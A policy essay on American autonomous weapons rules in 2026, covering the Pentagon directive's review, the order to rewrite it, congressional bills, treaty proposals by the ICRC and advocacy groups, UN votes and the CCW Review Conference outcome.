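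The policy's defenders disagree about how demanding the review is. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, called it "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz calls it "a simple checklist" based on existing rules and says it places no undue burden on the military services. In his view, developers have to show that a weapon works and that the military can use it lawfully, as they would for any weapon, and senior leaders take an extra look. Gubrud similarly called the criteria "unremarkable in substance" in 2015.

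If Horowitz and Gubrud are right, the restraint comes mainly from the officials who conduct the review. They can refuse a weapon or demand more evidence, but their successors could approve the same weapon under the same criteria.

The best-documented restraint so far came from the misreading of the directive that Kahn described in 2023. Two years later, Horowitz was still complaining that this misreading held back development.

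### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) inferred from the order that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons, which the directive allows. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

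On June 5, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum ordering a new version of the directive. In it, the White House said that previous administrations' "undue bureaucracy" had slowed the adoption of AI while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system the military depends on.

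The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied this definition literally, a new directive could be stricter than the current one on munitions that nobody can recall after launch.

The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December 2026, no updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the latest available. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it has changed.

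A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by June 26. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on AI recommendations, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and which staff worked on preventing civilian harm. Two questions concerned sabotage. Gallego feared that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops, which might lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights.

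Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the deadline had not yet passed. In the same article, an unnamed defense official said the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such statement, so confusion about its contents persists even among its defenders.

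Pentagon officials say they need speed because the technology and the threat are changing quickly. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to address an acquisition system that was falling behind (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command's planners want it to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

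Horowitz gave a more specific military reason in 2025, noting that jamming in Ukraine has disrupted remotely piloted weapons and that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This is a good argument for autonomy but a weak one for less review, since he thinks the existing requirements are easy enough to meet.

### What Congress might add

Congress could make the review harder to undo by writing it into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would do this. Its text largely follows a bill by Coons and Reed (2026), the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. According to Liang, human operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in or terminate their operation, and the weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons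 would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill sets criteria for testing, creates a repository for failures and near misses, and prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

As Liang describes them, these rules go further than the directive in at least one way. Horowitz imagines a future missile that finds its target with computer vision and that nobody can overrule after launch. The directive allows such a missile if it passes review, while the Senate text seems to forbid it unless lawmakers make an exception.

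In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS noted, doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. The Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the testing, but the department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

On June 5, the House Armed Services Committee approved a simpler version, which tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues but leaves more of the details to the department. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, but that Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions to use force. Price reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (October 26, 2026) that Congress was considering at least some safeguards. The Senate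 provisions do not appear to have become law since then.

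## Should the limits be written into a treaty?

Even if the directive were much stricter, critics would still object that the Pentagon writes its own rules, which a new administration can rewrite. American policy on antipersonnel landmines has changed repeatedly this way. President Obama restricted the mines in 2014, the first Trump administration loosened the restrictions in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022. The directive also binds only one department of one country, and it prohibits no weapon outright.

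Congress could deal with the first problem by putting limits into American law, but that would not bind Russia or China. A treaty would bind them if they joined it. It would also be harder to abandon, since a state that leaves the CCW must give a year's notice. But states do leave treaties. In 2025 several countries intended to withdraw from the ban on antipersonnel mines, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

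### What the critics would prohibit

The ICRC set out its position in May 2021. It recommended that states adopt new, legally binding rules of three kinds:

1. **Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.** These are weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because of how someone designed them or how someone uses them.
2. **Ban autonomous weapons that target people.** This covers both weapons designed to apply force against people and the use of other autonomous weapons for that purpose.
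3. **Regulate the rest.** States would limit the targets, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The other limits, on time, area, scale, civilian presence and human supervision, are much like those that Boulanin and colleagues recommended in 2020.

The first ban partly restates existing law, which already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The second is new, because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters. The directive lets Pentagon officials approve a weapon that selects those fighters on its own. The ICRC's rule would make that weapon illegal even if it never hit a civilian. The Harpy, which hunts radars, would remain legal within limits.

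Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want much the same structure, but they would base the first ban on a lack of meaningful human control rather than unpredictability. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September talks, Bonnie Docherty said the draft's prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that this change could wait for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also leaves that ban to the negotiations, but asks states to finish them within a year and go ahead without any country that refuses to join.

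The ban on targeting people leaves unclear how to treat weapons aimed at occupied vehicles. A munition that seeks out tanks is aimed at an object, but it kills the crew. Edwards reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". Negotiators would have to settle whether "in practice" includes people inside vehicles. If it does, the ban would cover a large share of the weapons that militaries want.

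### Accountability, dignity and civilian harm

Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, that an autonomous weapon could kill civilians unlawfully with nobody legally accountable. Courts generally convict a soldier of a war crime only if the soldier meant to commit it or knowingly ran the risk. Someone who launches a weapon that then does something unforeseeable has done neither. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer, because American law shields many military contractors.

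The United States replies that commanders remain responsible. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks, including the United States, agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A commander who launches a weapon without good reason to think the attack is lawful has broken the law, and a state answers for what its forces do. That is correct, but a commander who had good reasons and was wrong would go unpunished. The law already treats honest mistakes with ordinary weapons the same way, so the gap is not unique to autonomous ones. A treaty could narrow it by limiting how long or over what area a weapon may operate, because investigators could more easily prove that a commander exceeded such a limit than that the commander should have foreseen a software error.

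The argument from dignity applies even if the weapons make no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, even if they could follow the law. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" to describe software reducing a person to data. In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call for binding rules, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

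Washington has less to say about the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. In a working paper of November 4, 2026, which Edwards quoted, it argued that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, but a weapon could pass both tests and still violate human dignity. A better reply is that a soldier killed by an artillery shell, fired at a grid square by someone who never saw him, dies with no more dignity than one killed by a drone's software. I think this defeats the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading.

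It does not show that states should accept more killing in which no one chooses the victim. Most states have already banned antipersonnel mines, which kill in this way.

The two sides make opposite predictions about civilian harm. Human Rights Watch warned in 2025 that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and discriminate against vulnerable groups. The United States said in its working paper that "appropriate use of autonomous functions" can reduce the risks to civilians, compared with weapons that lack them. Testing these predictions would require comparing civilian casualties in similar attacks with and without autonomy, but military secrecy makes that difficult.

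The ICRC's rules would preserve much of the benefit that Washington describes, since they allow missile defenses and munitions that attack radars. But they would prohibit a weapon that could tell fighters from civilians better than a frightened soldier can. If engineers could build one, more people would die under the ban on targeting people than without it, and the ban's supporters would have to defend it on grounds of dignity alone.

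### Would rivals comply, and could anyone check?

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American officials also fear a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology only in the countries that obeyed it. Some countries near Russia seem to share this worry. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

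In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a treaty would have difficulty defining which weapons are prohibited, because autonomy arrives in small steps. They also argued that compliance would be hard to verify, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in software. They preferred to let states develop shared standards gradually from existing law.

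Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial answer in the same year. Militaries would keep sealed electronic records of each attack, with a digital fingerprint that exposes later tampering, and would open them to investigators when someone alleged a violation. The records could show whether a person ordered a particular attack, but they would not reveal an autonomous mode that a country kept for wartime. Anderson and Waxman's objection is therefore strong against a ban on possessing these weapons but weaker against limits on their use, since most of the law of armed conflict works without inspections.

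Both sides cite the war in Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots says rules are urgent because militaries are already deploying autonomous weapons there. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) also links the call for a treaty to the use of such weapons in Ukraine and other wars. Defenders of autonomy point to the jamming that cuts drones off from their pilots. But reports of "AI drones" often don't establish who chose the target. A drone that loses its signal and continues toward a vehicle its pilot selected would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, and many treaty proposals would not restrict it.

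### The voluntary alternatives

In December 2021 an American delegate in Geneva proposed a nonbinding code of conduct instead of a treaty, but the CCW's members never adopted one. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States announced its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which draws on Pentagon policies. It asks states to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

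The declaration covers all military AI, including dangerous uses that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss. But it bans nothing, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. Stop Killer Robots says "nothing less" than negotiations on a binding instrument is acceptable. It is also unclear how much influence the declaration still has, because the current administration has turned against even mild international texts on military AI.

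In its November 2026 paper, Washington kept the idea behind the code of conduct, proposing five more years of expert work toward a nonbinding instrument. It argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster than a treaty, and that such rules would avoid creating a separate legal regime for countries that ratified a treaty. The claim about speed is hard to believe because the Geneva talks began in 2014 and the proposal would extend them to 2031.

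### American votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but its votes show how the American position has hardened. The figures below are for the full Assembly. The first two years' figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and a later account by the same organization, and the 2025 figures come from the United Nations.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request | United States |
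|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views | Neither against nor abstaining |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York | Neither against nor abstaining |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva draft, "with a view to future negotiations" | Against |

The United States presumably voted yes in the first two years. It gave up little by doing so, since the 2024 resolution contained no mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch says the mandate was left out because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" it. In 2025 the United States voted no, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

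The reference to future negotiations may explain part of the change, but probably not all of it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticized the text as "a modest approach". That autumn, the United States also turned against a separate resolution on military AI that it had supported in 2024. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) quoted the U.S. explanation that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology.

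Support stayed at about the same level in 2026, with 163 states in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show whether the United States changed its vote.

### Geneva, September and November 2026

The experts' report of September 4 set out agreed elements for an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had welcomed the draft in August, saying it captured much of the substance of the talks. After last-minute changes, Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends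 with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the result a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The CCW's Review Conference opened on November 16 with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block the proposal.

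The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night its supporters accepted "instrument", which need not be binding, in place of "protocol". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

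Russia's role is clearer. It blocked the agenda on the first day and was still resisting the word "negotiate" on the last night. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* called the outcome "weakened by opposition from Russia", but also listed the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

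The United States had argued against a treaty before the conference began, and Løvold says that it and Russia both gradually weakened the text during the week. He reports no American objection to the two o'clock version. The United States may have been willing to accept that version, or it may have left Russia to reject it. Either way, his headline divides the blame more equally between the two countries than his account of the final hours supports.

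Washington did not get everything it wanted. The new mandate lasts two years instead of five, and a binding protocol remains possible. Conference president Julien Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows states to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). But the United States and Russia can each still veto a binding result.

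Treaty supporters have ways around that veto. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the members, at least 65 states, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made either way would bind only the countries that joined it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.
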